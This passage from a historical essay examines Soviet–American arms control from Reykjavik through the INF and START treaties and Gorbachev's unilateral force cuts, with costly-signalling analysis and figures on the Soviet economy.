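The two sides came close to agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Each would remove all of its missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads elsewhere, the Soviet Union in Asia and the United States on its own territory. On the last afternoon, both sides made larger offers on other weapons. Edward Rowny, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, recalled that Gorbachev proposed to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2000, while Reagan proposed to eliminate only ballistic missiles, by 1996. Reagan's version would have favoured the United States, which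 was stronger in bombers and cruise missiles. But at one point Reagan said that he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev immediately agreed.

Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on where the United States might test SDI. Their last session ran from 3.25 to 6.50 pm with an hour's break, according to the Reagan Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, counted twenty times that afternoon when Gorbachev insisted on keeping SDI in the laboratory. Rowny and his colleagues had told Reagan that Gorbachev was simply trying to kill the programme. Reagan refused the restriction, and the summit ended without an agreement.

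In *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, recalls that the programme had few if any technical accomplishments in 1986, so a ban on testing in space would have hardly affected it for some time. Shultz had recognised this before the summit and advised Reagan to "give them the sleeves from our vest". By the same reasoning, Gorbachev risked little by letting the tests go ahead.

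Yonas's explanation is that the Soviet military had given Gorbachev an inflated picture of SDI. According to one briefing paper, the Americans expected a layered defence to let through at most 0.1 percent of attacking missiles, which would require three independent layers, each stopping 90 percent. Another put the Soviet Union four to five years behind in research on space-based defences. Military advisers also wanted to delay the American programme "to gain the time to conduct analogous work in our own country". The laboratory limit therefore appealed both to people who wanted to match SDI and to those who wanted to avoid a race in space.

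Shultz told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced the United States already possessed a successful technology. This was Shultz's impression, and Gorbachev also had advice from Velikhov, who was far more sceptical about SDI. But Gorbachev had reason to be cautious even if he did not believe the worst briefings. If the two countries had eliminated most of their missiles within ten years, even a mediocre American defence would have been more dangerous to the Soviet Union.

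On 14 October Gorbachev told the Politburo that only agreement on all his proposals could guarantee Soviet security. He warned the Foreign Ministry against tricks and insisted on "only the package", according to the National Security Archive's translation of the record. The Politburo kept to this position for just over four months.

### Untying the package

In early February 1987 a group from the Council on Foreign Relations, including former US secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow. According to the National Security Archive's (2019) summary of their meeting with Akhromeyev, he defended the package, and the Americans replied that the talks could not advance unless the two governments negotiated each issue separately.

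On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memorandum recommending the same course. His reasons were mainly political. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran and aid to rebels in Nicaragua, had weakened Reagan, who had less than two years left in office. Yakovlev argued that only a major Soviet initiative could produce a treaty before Reagan left. The Soviet Union was also due to resume nuclear testing the next day, and a new offer would limit the damage to its image in Europe. Yakovlev implied that the necessary concessions would not harm Soviet security, but he did not base his case on the military balance or on SDI, which surprised the archive's editors.

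The Politburo agreed to untie the package on 26 February. Gromyko formally proposed it, although the editors think the senior members had probably settled the matter before the session. Gorbachev argued that it was the only way to restart the Geneva talks, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, repeated the point about European opinion. All the members present spoke in favour, including Yegor Ligachev and the defence minister, Sokolov, who later criticised the treaty for conceding too much. Gorbachev announced the offer two days later.

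These records make it hard to attribute the decision directly to confidence in countermeasures. Military planners had begun to work out how a smaller force could get through an American defence, and Andrei Sakharov had told a Moscow conference that month that SDI would be easy to get around. But the leadership did not approve the countermeasure programmes until the summer. The prospect of an adequate answer to SDI may have made the concession easier to accept, but the concession's advocates cited Reagan's remaining time in office and opinion in Europe. Moscow was also still interested in limiting SDI. On the same day, in a decision Podvig cites, the Central Committee discussed the need to agree on which tests to allow in space.

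### What the INF Treaty required

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that Gorbachev and Reagan signed on 8 December 1987 was much broader than the bargain they had nearly reached at Reykjavik. In April Shultz had asked for it to cover shorter-range missiles. The Soviet Union had hundreds of them and the United States had none in service, but Shultz wanted the right to match the Soviet number. Gorbachev replied that both countries should eliminate the whole class, and he offered to give up the Soviet intermediate-range missiles in Asia too. Shultz had no instructions to accept a worldwide ban and, in the archive editors' view, does not seem to have grasped the offer. Two days later Gorbachev told the Politburo that the conversation had been "good but empty". The summary of that session mentions none of his concessions.

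NATO endorsed the elimination of both classes in June, and in July Gorbachev formally adopted a worldwide ban. The ban was easier to verify than the Reykjavik terms, which would have let each side keep 100 warheads. The SS-20 was mobile, so the Soviet Union could have brought missiles back from Asia in a crisis, and an inspector who found one would have had to determine whether the treaty allowed it. Under a complete ban, any missile left after the deadline would be a violation.

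The National Security Archive gives the number of missiles that each country destroyed, and its figures add up to the totals usually cited:

| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate range (1,000 to 5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter range (500 to 1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The difference in warheads was greater, at about 3,150 Soviet to 846 American, because the Soviet missiles included 654 SS-20s with three warheads each, while every other missile on either side carried one. The treaty required both countries to destroy the missiles and launchers but allowed them to remove and keep the nuclear devices from the warheads.

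The treaty did not cover British and French nuclear forces. Moscow had wanted to count them on NATO's side, since their missiles could reach the Soviet Union as easily as American ones, but Gorbachev dropped this demand at Reykjavik.

Giving up the SS-23 angered the Soviet military more than any other concession. The Soviet side gave the range of this new and highly mobile missile, known in Russian as the Oka, as 400 km, below the treaty's lower limit of 500 km. But Shultz insisted on including it in the treaty, and the Soviet Union destroyed 239 of them. Gorbachev told the Politburo in July that giving it up would "deliver a blow" to the shorter-range Pershing missiles in West Germany. The Pentagon had proposed converting some Pershing IIs to a shorter range and giving them to the West Germans. In August the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, announced that his country would destroy its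 own Pershings once the United States and the Soviet Union had eliminated their missiles.

The State Department history *Milestones* explains that INF was the first treaty between the two countries that required them to destroy existing weapons instead of limiting future deployments. Earlier agreements had also relied mainly on satellites and other remote observation for verification. In March 1987 the United States proposed inspections at "any time and place", and to its surprise the Soviet Union accepted. Both countries then had to open sensitive sites. Aviation Week (1987) reported that a memorandum attached to the treaty listed military and contractor facilities in the United States that Soviet officials could inspect at short notice.

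Akhromeyev was soon offering more inspection than the Americans wanted. At the December summit he suggested that inspectors under a future strategic arms treaty could count the bombs on each bomber, but Nitze told him, "We cannot agree to that."

### Whether it was a bad bargain

Soviet critics of the treaty had a substantial case. The Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and lost a modern weapon that, by Soviet figures, fell outside the treaty's range limits. Britain and France kept their missiles, and Moscow won no limits on SDI. Gorbachev himself complained to Shultz in October that the Americans were trying to "squeeze as much as possible out of us". He knew his military objected to the unequal cuts, but told the Politburo in July that such cuts were justified if they cleared Europe of nuclear weapons.

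Geography provides a better defence of the treaty, because American intermediate-range missiles in Europe could hit Soviet territory, while Soviet missiles of the same range could not hit the continental United States. Gorbachev told The Moscow Times (2012) that a Pershing II could reach Moscow in five minutes and compared this to "holding a gun to our head". He called the Soviet deployment of medium-range missiles a mistake because it had allowed the Americans to install the Pershings.

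Five minutes would have left Soviet leaders almost no time to check a warning or order a response. This made retaliation less certain, since missiles that survived a first strike would be of little use if nobody were left to launch them. It also raised the risk that a false alarm would start a war. American officials maintained that the Pershing II's range, about 1,800 km, was too short to reach Moscow from West Germany. Soviet planners did not rely on this claim when they designed Moscow's missile defence.

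The Soviet Union gave up less than the totals suggest, because it kept its strategic warheads, and some of these could cover the European targets assigned to the SS-20s. Trading 1,846 Soviet missiles for 846 American ones could therefore improve Soviet security if the 846 included the weapons Soviet leaders feared most. The Soviet military supported the treaty for this reason, according to the National Security Archive, although many officers opposed including the shorter-range missiles.

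Their objection was reasonable. The Oka gave Soviet forces a modern weapon for a European battlefield, and destroying it did not remove the Pershing IIs already deployed. Gorbachev could argue that a total ban stopped the Americans from building up to the Soviet level in shorter-range missiles or stationing converted Pershings in West Germany. It is hard to know whether he could have got the same result while keeping the Oka. The documents describe its inclusion as the step that allowed a breakthrough, and Shultz had made it a priority.

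American critics thought the treaty was a bad bargain for their own side. Kissinger, former president Richard Nixon and former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft objected that it removed nuclear weapons from Europe while leaving the Soviet Union with much larger conventional forces. Their argument was about what NATO needed the missiles for, which supports the view that missile totals were a poor measure of who had gained. It became somewhat weaker a year later, when Gorbachev announced large cuts in those conventional forces.

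In return, Gorbachev also hoped to sign a treaty halving strategic weapons in 1988, before Reagan left office, but he did not get it in time. In May 1987, preparing for his first visit to Washington, he dictated to his aide Anatoly Chernyaev a plan that ranged from strategic and chemical weapons to wars in the Middle East and Central America. Reagan's administration was divided and took up few of these proposals. It had even instructed its negotiators to offer a seven-year commitment to the ABM Treaty, down from ten years at Reykjavik.

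### What Moscow conceded on SDI, and when

Podvig writes that the Soviet Union effectively dropped the SDI issue at a summit in Washington in September 1987, but the summit took place from 7 to 10 December, and his date is evidently a slip. Shevardnadze arrived in Washington on 15 September with a letter in which Gorbachev still warned of "strategic offensive weapons in space". Shevardnadze and Shultz agreed in principle on the INF Treaty and on a summit, but set no date for the summit. The two sides still could not settle on one when Shultz visited Moscow in October, and Gorbachev proposed the first ten days of December in a letter of 28 October.

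His description of what Moscow conceded also needs qualification. At the White House on 9 December, Reagan proposed a new treaty under which neither country would deploy a national missile defence for an agreed number of years. Both could test in space during that period and deploy afterwards on six months' notice. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gorbachev rejected this as an invitation to join the United States in a kind of SDI. He said Moscow did not intend to build such a system and would find a different, cheaper response if the Americans deployed one.

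He then made his main concession, saying that the United States could pursue SDI if it kept to the ABM Treaty. He asked only that neither country withdraw from the treaty for ten years, and offered to make it nine if that would help. The two countries could discuss what to do next before the period ended, and afterwards the United States would be free to deploy. At Reykjavik he had demanded that SDI stay in the laboratory, whereas he now relied on the existing treaty. But he still interrupted Shultz to insist that an agreement on strategic weapons "had to be linked to the ABM Treaty".

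This left unresolved what the ABM Treaty permitted. Reagan argued that it restricted interceptor missiles of the kind known in 1972 and allowed the United States to develop and test systems based on other physical principles. Gorbachev replied that the Americans had adopted this interpretation only after SDI appeared and had found a lawyer to justify it. Both governments could therefore promise to observe the treaty while disagreeing about what it allowed.

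The joint statement of 10 December, published by the Reagan Library (1987), did this. The two sides would observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" while carrying out research, development and testing "which are permitted by the ABM Treaty". They would not withdraw from it for a period they had yet to agree on. According to a separate U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Akhromeyev complained, apparently during the summit, that a draft text on the subject contained mutually exclusive obligations. When a reporter asked Reagan whether the understanding resolved the SDI question or postponed it, he answered, "It resolves it." The Harvard Crimson (1987) noted that Shultz was much less optimistic.

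Shultz had the better reading. At the signing ceremony two days earlier, Gorbachev had called for deep strategic cuts "subject to preserving the ABM treaty", as the Los Angeles Times' *Missile-Cut Treaty Is Signed, Called Only a Beginning* reported. Another U.S. State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* records Shevardnadze still emphasising this link after the Moscow summit of 1988 and objecting to allowing unlimited sensors in space.

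The main change came in September 1989, when Shevardnadze met James Baker, the new secretary of state, in Wyoming. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* reported that the Soviet Union no longer required an agreement on space weapons before it would complete a strategic arms treaty. Soviet officials also said they could accept some testing of devices in space. But Shevardnadze still insisted that both sides abide by the ABM Treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year*. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, Rowny called this a typical Soviet loophole, because Moscow still interpreted the treaty as prohibiting most of SDI.

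Linkage therefore ended in stages:

| Date | Soviet condition for cutting intermediate-range missiles | Soviet condition for cutting strategic weapons |
|---|---|---|
| October 1986 | Agreement on the whole package, including a laboratory limit on SDI | The same |
| February 1987 | None concerning SDI | Limits on SDI |
| December 1987 | Treaty signed | No withdrawal from the ABM Treaty for nine or ten years |
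| September 1989 | | Continued observance of the ABM Treaty, with no separate agreement on space weapons |

The dispute over testing continued, but the pressure now came from Washington. In 1990 the chief American negotiator, Richard Burt, warned Baker in a *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks* that requiring explicit Soviet consent to test weapons in orbit would be "reverse linkage". The United States would be making its own interpretation of the ABM Treaty a condition for strategic cuts.

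### The strategic treaty and what came after

Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in July 1991. Its main limits followed the outline Gorbachev and Reagan had recorded in December 1987. Each country could have up to 1,600 strategic missiles and bombers carrying up to 6,000 warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union also had to halve its force of heavy missiles, to 154 with 1,540 warheads.

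The actual arsenals would be larger because the counting rules assigned bombers fewer weapons than they could carry. The Macau Daily Times put the remaining forces at about 9,000 American and 7,000 Soviet warheads. START contained no agreement on space weapons. It also did not cover sea-launched cruise missiles, which Gorbachev had wanted to limit since January 1986. Von Hippel notes, however, that the United States made an unverified commitment to deploy no more than 880 of these missiles with nuclear warheads.

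By then SDI had become much less ambitious. George H. W. Bush let Reagan's version lapse, but Republicans in Congress kept the missile defence effort going. President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never come into force, but it continued to reduce its deployed strategic forces under other agreements rather than return to an unrestricted build-up. The last of these agreements, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its counting rules.

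The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the first Trump administration withdrew after accusing Russia of testing a cruise missile within the prohibited range. Von Hippel writes that Washington was also eager to match China's growing force of land-based missiles, which the treaty had never covered.

New START expired in February 2026. Von Hippel writes that the United States could double its deployed warheads relatively quickly by loading reserve warheads into spare room on its missiles. In 2023, a commission created by Congress had recommended that the United States prepare to load some or all of its reserve warheads, citing the additional targets created by China's nuclear expansion.

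In May 2025 President Donald Trump presented plans for a "Golden Dome for America", a national missile defence that would include interceptors in space. Von Hippel calls it a revival of Reagan's fantasy. Earlier that month, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping had called the project deeply destabilising in a joint statement, and the Chinese foreign ministry later urged Washington to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder. He called the plan a sovereign American matter but said events would require Russia and the United States to resume contacts on strategic stability.

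## Unilateral Soviet reductions from 1985 to 1991

The INF Treaty obliged both countries to destroy missiles, but the Soviet Union also stopped some activities and cut some forces when no treaty required the United States to do the same. Gorbachev went much further with such unilateral steps than his predecessors, but he was not the first to take them. In August 1983 Andropov's government declared a moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons, which Podvig attributes partly to an international campaign by scientists to ban the weapons.

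Moscow gave up little under that moratorium, because the Soviet Union already had an interceptor while the United States was still developing a new one. The moratorium also covered only tests, so Soviet designers could keep working on new weapons. It did not stop the American tests of 1984, after which Moscow began work on the Kontakt rocket.

### The nuclear test moratorium

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*, a private American centre proposed a worldwide ban on nuclear tests to Reagan in 1984. When the State Department rejected the proposal, the centre wrote to Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor, to propose a moratorium.

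Gorbachev announced a unilateral moratorium on nuclear tests on 29 July 1985. It took effect on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and was to last until the end of the year. NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reported that Reagan refused to join, saying that the United States lagged behind in perfecting advanced weapons. American officials added that they could not verify a ban and that SDI needed some tests. Reagan offered instead to let Soviet experts watch a test in Nevada. At a Moscow news conference, the diplomat Georgy Kornienko asked why they should go and "consecrate by their presence these tests" (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

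Gorbachev extended the moratorium several times, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* gives the early dates. In January 1986 he extended it to the end of March, and then until the next American test. The United States tested on 10 April, and TASS announced the next day that the moratorium was over. After the Chernobyl accident later that month, however, Gorbachev renewed it until August, when he extended it to 1 January 1987. Soviet tests resumed in February 1987, after a pause of nearly nineteen months. By the time the two governments agreed later that year to open full negotiations on testing, the Soviet Union had carried out sixteen tests since the moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*.

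It is difficult to say how much the Soviet Union sacrificed by pausing its tests. General Chervov declined to tell reporters how many it had cancelled. *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American research group, argued that Moscow had stopped only after completing its tests for 1985. That may explain the first five months of the pause, but not the following year. In August 1986 the American government's media analysts at FBIS (1986) noticed that Gorbachev was trying unusually hard to justify the extension to the Soviet public, and thought he might be under pressure to resume testing. The moratorium probably became a greater sacrifice for him as it went on.

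Reagan responded by proposing talks on better verification of a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In July 1986 the two governments agreed that experts would discuss testing without preconditions (Djerejian, 1986, *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary for Foreign Affairs Djerejian*). The United States continued testing, but the moratorium helped Reagan's critics at home. Peace Magazine's *Recent Months in Review* reported that 46 senators had asked him to negotiate a complete test ban and that 160 religious leaders had urged him to join the moratorium.

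Also in July 1986, von Hippel recounts, Velikhov arranged for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Seismometers record the waves that an underground explosion sends through rock. Instruments near a test site can detect smaller explosions than distant instruments can, which makes secret testing harder. The Soviet Union was not testing at the time, so the stations had no Soviet explosions to record. They mattered because they showed that Moscow would allow foreigners to place instruments near a secret military site, more than a year before it signed the INF Treaty, which provided for inspections.

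The stations addressed only Washington's objection about verification. In its letter to the private centre, the State Department had also argued that testing helped to ensure "a credible U.S. deterrent", and easier verification did not remove that reason for testing.

### The United Nations speech

Gorbachev first offered to cut conventional forces only if NATO did too. At the Moscow summit in May 1988 he proposed that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, each remove 500,000 troops from Europe. American officials said they had seen almost all of the proposal before and had largely rejected it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*. In June Georgy Arbatov, head of Moscow's institute for American studies, carefully suggested to Gorbachev that a unilateral cut, in tanks for example, might impress Europeans and speed up negotiations with the next American president.

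By late October Gorbachev had decided to act alone. According to the National Security Archive, he told the full Politburo about the cuts on 3 November, with the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, in the room. He mentioned only at the end that they would be unilateral, and he gave no numbers. Six days later he ordered the Defence Ministry to plan withdrawals from Eastern Europe, according to Evangelista's *Explaining the Cold War's end*.

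On 7 December, in the speech published as *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)* (1988), Gorbachev announced cuts that did not depend on talks with NATO. The Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people within two years. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband by 1991. The Soviet forces in those countries would also lose assault landing units and the units that help an advancing army cross rivers. The remaining divisions would give up many of their tanks and adopt an "unambiguously defensive" structure.

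The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), a joint assessment by American intelligence agencies, provides most of the totals needed to calculate the shares below. The personnel shares come from two Los Angeles Times commentaries of the time, *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika* and *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*.

| Area | Promised cut | Approximate share of Soviet forces there |
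|---|---|---|
| All areas | 500,000 people | 10 percent |
| Eastern Europe and the European Soviet Union | 10,000 tanks | 23 percent |
| Eastern Europe and the European Soviet Union | 8,500 artillery systems | 16 percent |
| Eastern Europe and the European Soviet Union | 800 combat aircraft | Estimates differ |
| Eastern Europe alone | 50,000 people | 10 percent |
| Eastern Europe alone | 5,000 tanks, later 5,300 | Half |
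| Eastern Europe alone | Six tank divisions | 20 percent of all divisions |

In the text that the Los Angeles Times (1988) printed, Gorbachev counted the 10,000 tanks across the allied countries and the European part of the Soviet Union, so about half would come from Eastern Europe. One of the National Security Archive's summaries instead places all of them in Eastern Europe. The National Intelligence Council attributed 260,000 of the 500,000 soldiers to areas east of the Urals and in the south, and thought that 60,000 of these were probably men coming home from the war in Afghanistan.

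### Which tanks went, and where

By September 1989 the Soviet army had withdrawn up to 2,800 tanks from Eastern Europe, about half the number promised, and had removed three tank divisions from its forces there. Progress was slower across the wider European zone. American analysts could identify only about 1,600 tanks that had left the force altogether, most of them old models such as the T-10 and T-54.

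Soviet officials kept changing their account of what would happen to the tanks. In January 1989 Akhromeyev said that the army would destroy all 5,000 tanks leaving Eastern Europe. Two days later Gorbachev said that half of the 10,000 would be destroyed and the rest converted to civilian use. By May Mikhail Moiseyev, who had become chief of the General Staff after Akhromeyev resigned, was reserving the right to keep the equipment. In July Yazov acknowledged that some tanks were going to other units and some into storage.

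The army was using the withdrawal to modernise. T-64s from East Germany went to units and depots in the Soviet Union, where they replaced tanks from the 1950s, and the divisions that stayed in East Germany would have only the newer T-80. Those divisions' artillery battalions also grew from 18 guns to 24, and tank divisions received an additional artillery battalion.

Western sceptics had expected something like this. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* asked whether the tanks would simply move to the rear, and calculated that the Warsaw Pact would still have twice as many tanks as NATO between the Atlantic and the Urals. The National Intelligence Council also found military reasons for the reorganisation. Cheap antitank weapons had made large tank forces more vulnerable, and Soviet planners wanted more infantry and artillery at the front. On this reading,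 Gorbachev gave up weapons of little value and won praise for changes his generals needed anyway.

The sceptics were right about most of the tanks that the army scrapped, but not about those it withdrew from Eastern Europe. The council described the T-64 as older but "fully capable", and noted that the Soviet army had been planning to expand its tank forces until Gorbachev's speech. Location also mattered a great deal, because NATO's worst fear was an attack with little warning, and a T-64 in a depot beyond the Urals could not take part in one. The council concluded that losing half the tanks in Eastern Europe would significantly weaken the Warsaw Pact's ability to attack, even if the army brought in many more infantry vehicles. A deep offensive would first require "a massive and lengthy mobilization", which NATO would have time to notice.

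The Soviet Union had no formal obligation to finish the withdrawals and could still reverse them. A reversal would have required moving thousands of tanks back across Eastern Europe, whereas ending a test moratorium required only an announcement.

### Why a one-sided step might persuade a rival

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for reversing an arms race called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A government announces a modest conciliatory step in advance and carries it out however the other side first reacts. It then takes further steps in different fields, accepting more risk as the rival responds. In this way it can begin to reduce mistrust without first negotiating a treaty, which mistrust may make impossible.

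Osgood's method does not explain why a suspicious rival should believe conciliatory gestures. Kydd (2000) answered with a theory of costly signals. Suppose a state is either security-seeking, and would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, or aggressive, and would rather exploit it. Both types can make friendly speeches, so speeches reveal little. A step that exposes the state to real danger if its rival takes advantage reveals more, because a security-seeking state will accept more risk for the sake of mutual cooperation than an aggressive one will. The risk has to be one that an aggressive state would be especially unwilling to take. Removing river-crossing units from East Germany meets this condition well, because a state planning to invade Western Europe would want them there.

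Bayes' rule shows how far such a step should change an observer's mind. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the Soviet Union seeks only security. The official also thinks that a security-seeking state would make the cuts with probability 0.8 and an aggressive state with probability 0.2. After seeing the cuts, the official's belief should be:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

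The cuts roughly double the official's confidence that the Soviet Union is not aggressive, but leave a probability of more than a third that it is. A second step of the same strength would raise that confidence to about 0.87 if it were independent evidence rather than part of the same decision.

A step that gives up little changes the official's belief much less. If an aggressive state would declare a test moratorium with probability 0.7, because it can resume testing whenever it likes, the belief rises only from 0.3 to about 0.33. The same reasoning applies to the sceptical reading of the tank cuts. If the cuts suited the Soviet army's own plans, an aggressive government might have made them with probability 0.5, and the official's belief would rise to only 0.41.

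Two people can also agree on what a cut shows but disagree about the country that made it. An official who starts at 0.05 would reach only 0.17 after the first set of cuts. All these probabilities are invented, and nobody could have measured the real ones in 1988, but they illustrate how an official could take the cuts seriously and still doubt Gorbachev.

### Tanks against moratoria

Kydd tested his account against the opinions expressed by American leaders and analysts and in newspaper editorials. According to Walsh's *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (2007), he found that Gorbachev's 1985 proposals to stop nuclear tests and missile deployments had little effect on American views of Soviet motives. Those views changed after Gorbachev accepted the elimination of intermediate-range missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan, cut conventional forces and let communist governments fall in Eastern Europe.

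Gorbachev promised far larger cuts in his New York speech than American intelligence had thought likely. As he spoke, the CIA analyst Douglas MacEachin was telling a Senate committee that his colleagues had struggled to get a hearing even for the possibility of a unilateral cut of 50,000 to 60,000 troops. He said a forecast of 500,000 would have made people think they were crazy. General Andrew Goodpaster, a former NATO commander, called the cuts "the most significant step since NATO was founded". In the British parliament, the minister William Waldegrave welcomed them as a first step, although the Warsaw Pact would still have about 2.5 times as many tanks and guns as NATO, down from three times (Hansard, 1988).

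The promised tank withdrawals therefore seem to have influenced Western opinion more than the nuclear test moratoria did. The comparison is imperfect because, by the time of Gorbachev's speech in December 1988, the INF Treaty was in force, Soviet troops were leaving Afghanistan and foreign inspectors were visiting Soviet missile bases, so his audience already had reasons to believe him. Still, the withdrawals addressed NATO's main fear in Europe, which a halt to nuclear tests could not do.

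Government policy changed more slowly than opinion. Reagan told Gorbachev that the speech "all sounded good to him", and President-elect Bush asked for time to review the issues. According to Evangelista, Bush's review delayed further progress for nearly a year. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, later dismissed the speech as largely rhetorical and feared that an early summit would make Americans less vigilant. The National Security Archive's editors blame this caution for a lost year of arms reductions. The caution was excessive in hindsight, but in December 1988 the Soviet army had not yet withdrawn any tanks, and it soon began to qualify its promises.

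Kydd's model explains why a government might trust its rival more, but trust does not always lead it to make concessions of its own. *Reply* (Collins 1999) defends the view that Gorbachev followed something close to Osgood's method, and argues that the Reagan administration accepted Soviet concessions without reciprocating and credited them to its own toughness. If a government believes that pressure is producing concessions, each new concession gives it a reason to keep up the pressure. Allied ministers worried about their military budgets. On the day of the speech, the Italian defence minister, Valerio Zanone, complained to Nitze that parliaments were becoming "infected with the sense of diminished threat", which made those budgets harder to defend.

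Walsh adds that several people usually have to agree before new beliefs become policy. By 1990 the White House and Congress largely agreed on how to reassure Moscow about a united Germany in NATO, but they disagreed about economic aid to Eastern Europe. Congress was willing to spend more than Bush, who worried about the budget deficit. Further evidence of Soviet goodwill could not settle this dispute, because it was about who should pay.

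The moratorium on nuclear tests is also a poor test of Osgood's method, because Gorbachev made it conditional on American restraint. Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff cite this objection in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, a statistical study of reported events between the two countries from 1948 to 1989. They found that Gorbachev's coming to power did more to improve Soviet behaviour towards the United States than his individual initiatives did. Because this finding concerns the causes of Soviet policy, it cannot show whether the initiatives persuaded Americans. The effect of a new leader is also hard to separate from the effects of the initiatives he launched.

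NATO did accept limits on its own conventional forces in November 1990, when it signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe with the Warsaw Pact. The American analysts had named such a treaty as one of Gorbachev's aims for the cuts, which probably helped by reducing the imbalance between the two alliances. But by then communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and Germany had reunited, so the treaty cannot show what the cuts would have achieved by themselves.

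### The exchanges of 1991

The quickest response to a unilateral step came in the autumn of 1991, and this time the United States moved first. Bush ordered most American tactical (short-range) nuclear weapons home without negotiating a treaty, because he was concerned about the security of Soviet nuclear weapons as the country broke up. According to von Hippel, more than 3,000 artillery shells, short-range missiles and bombs left the territory of NATO allies, where several hundred bombs remained. Gorbachev reciprocated at once by removing nuclear weapons from the Soviet ground forces, but kept about 3,500 tactical warheads for the navy, the air force, and air and missile defence.

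Bidgood's *Just GRIT and Bear It* counts Bush among the presidents who used Osgood's approach. The exchange did follow that approach, since Bush announced a step and Gorbachev quickly responded in kind. But it needed less trust than Osgood had in mind, because both governments had reason to want fewer nuclear shells scattered among army units during a political collapse. The National Security Archive's editors argue that the same withdrawals were possible in early 1989. Gorbachev might well have agreed to them then, but Bush's main reason for acting in 1991 did not yet exist.

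In October 1991 Gorbachev declared a second moratorium on nuclear tests. Large protests had already ended testing in Kazakhstan two years earlier, after an underground explosion leaked radioactivity. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, continued the moratorium when the Soviet Union dissolved. This time the United States responded. In September 1992 Congress voted to end American testing after at most fifteen more explosions for safety and reliability, and the Clinton administration later decided that it did not need even those. The second moratorium demanded no more of Moscow than the first and was just as easy to reverse, but by the time Congress voted, the Soviet Union no longer existed and American supporters of testing had lost their strongest argument.

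## How much economic decline and American pressure explain

By the end of 1988 Gorbachev had agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles and promised to cut the armed forces by 500,000, while the United States had given up much less. A common explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford to compete. Some writers also credit Reagan, arguing that his military build-up, especially SDI, set a pace the Soviet economy could not match. These claims need to be tested separately, because the economy could have been in serious trouble for other reasons while SDI added little to the cost of competing.

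### A slowing economy

Soviet growth had been slowing since about 1960. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, trace the slowdown in three sets of figures: the official Soviet statistics, which exaggerated output; the CIA's reworking of them, which many economists think was still too high; and a gloomier series by the Russian economist G. I. Khanin, whose methods economists still dispute. Growth falls in all three, but depending on the series, the Soviet Union in 1985 faced either years of slow growth or a fall in output.

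Soviet leaders tended to take the more pessimistic view of the economy. Vadim Medvedev, a member of the Politburo, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed industrial growth had stopped by the early 1980s and real incomes had fallen. Growth figures also understated the problem, because many Soviet goods were so poorly made that they soon needed replacing. The Soviet Union was far behind the United States in advanced technology. In 1987 Soviet factories made 51,000 personal computers, compared with about 8.7 million made in American factories.

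Soviet leaders cared most about how their economy compared with that of the United States. The CIA estimated that the Soviet economy peaked relative to the American one in 1970, at 57 percent of its size. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster, which added up to a gap of some 10 percent. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that Britain changed its foreign policy before the First World War after falling behind Germany at a slightly slower rate.

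Gorbachev also had bad luck with oil. Oil and gas earned most of the hard currency with which the Soviet Union bought Western grain and machinery, and the world price of oil more than halved between late 1985 and the summer of 1986. Brooks and Wohlforth collected figures for the years that followed from the CIA, Soviet statistics and later studies:

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
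| Growth of output (percent) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Budget deficit (percent of output) | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 |
| Internal debt (percent of output) | 20 | 22 | 36 | 43 |
| Balance of payments in convertible currencies (billion dollars) | 0.6 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −3.7 |

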